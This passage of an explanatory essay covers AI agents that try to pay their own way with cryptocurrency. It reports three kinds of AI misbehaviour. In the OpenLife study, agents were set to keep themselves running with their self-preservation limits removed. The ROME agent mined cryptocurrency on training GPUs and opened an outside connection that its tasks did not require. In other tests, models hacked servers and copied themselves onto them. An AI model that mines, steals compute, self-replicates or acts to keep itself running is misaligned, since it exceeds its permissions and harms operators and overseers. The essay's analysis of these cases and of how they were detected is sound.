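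An agent that runs out of money might not be gone for good. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, points out that an agent on a blockchain goes bankrupt rather than dying, and that anyone can revive it later by sending it money. This requires a surviving copy of the agent's program and memory, which a commercial host would normally delete some time after the rent stopped.

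Bankless could not confirm that Conway's service works at any meaningful scale, and no published accounts show what Automatons have earned. Whoever starts an Automaton also has to put the first coins in its wallet or find someone who will. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to the project, arguing that agents like this lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI, an objection that would apply even if the agents could cover their own costs.

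### Less famous attempts

Promoters have a reason to publicise agents that make money, especially if they own some of the agent's coins, so reports of failures are harder to find. *The $200/Month CEO*, a newsletter about businesses run by AI, describes one called Grove that tried to sell a $2,500 service by e-mail. According to the newsletter, Grove closed because it lacked a reputation and contacts, which are problems for any new business. A human founder could have met customers in person, but Grove could only send e-mails from an address nobody recognised.

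*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller record of slow progress. Researchers in Japan ran six agents on the open internet for about 12 weeks, up to mid-June 2026. Each agent had a fixed monthly budget and would stop operating if the budget ran out. The researchers removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation and gave the agents no task except to keep going.

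At first, software woke one agent every five minutes, and dozens of overnight wake-ups at a few cents each used most of its daily budget, so the researchers lengthened the interval. The agents then tried to earn money by publishing their work, but they ran into blocked payment channels and failed logins, and readers mostly ignored what they posted in bulk. The researchers report a first self-earned income from outside the project, a modest result for six agents over 12 weeks.

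People also helped the agents a lot, creating their accounts, repairing failures and making system changes the agents asked for. Masumori and colleagues write that an agent cannot obtain an identity, a wallet or legal standing on its own. They are too pessimistic about the wallet, since any program can create one, but their experience with accounts is consistent with the tests in which models failed identity checks. In these 12 weeks, the agents' main difficulty was reaching paying customers, and the strictness of exchanges had little effect.

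OpenLife is more informative than a success story about a single agent because the researchers chose to follow six agents before knowing how any would do. The total is also known for Spore.fun, where one of 14 agents survived. Nobody knows how many people have started an Automaton or copied Truth Terminal, so the share of such agents that succeed could be very low even if a few become rich.

### Mining on the operator's machines

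An agent can also obtain coins without selling anything. Many blockchains pay new coins to people who mine, meaning that their computers do calculations for the network. In *Let It Flow* (2025), a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba reports that an agent began mining during its own training.

The team was training a model called ROME to carry out programming tasks by trial and error. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and signs of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. When the alerts kept returning, they compared the alert times with their training records and found that the traffic matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency and, in one case, had opened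 a connection that could let an outside computer in, although its tasks required neither.

The firewall's records match the agent's own, which is good evidence that the agent started the mining. There is much less evidence that it was trying to support itself. The researchers describe the mining as a side effect of training, and they report on network traffic and GPU use, not on whether any coins were received or spent. They responded by training the model on examples of safe behaviour, and Axios's *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that they also tightened its restrictions. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Axios's questions.

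An agent can mine new coins without an on-ramp or a customer, and the coins have no earlier owner who could report them stolen. But mining is a poor source of income for an agent that pays for its compute. If an agent rented a GPU for $48 a day and mined $2 worth of coins a day, it would lose $46 a day. Wu reports that AI work earns much more than mining from the same supply of power, which is why mining companies are moving into AI. An honest agent with a GPU should therefore use it for paid work instead of mining.

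Mining is profitable when someone else pays for the computing, as Alibaba's team unknowingly did for the agent ROME. An exchange could not have detected this mining, because ROME had bought nothing and may never have had a coin to sell. It was detected by a firewall.

### Stolen compute

An agent that runs on stolen compute doesn't need to pay for it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes tests in which models copied themselves onto servers they had broken into. Payment controls can make compute more expensive to buy, but they don't make it harder to steal. Strict controls might even make theft more attractive to an agent that could otherwise have paid. Only secure machines and owners who notice unauthorized use can stop this theft.
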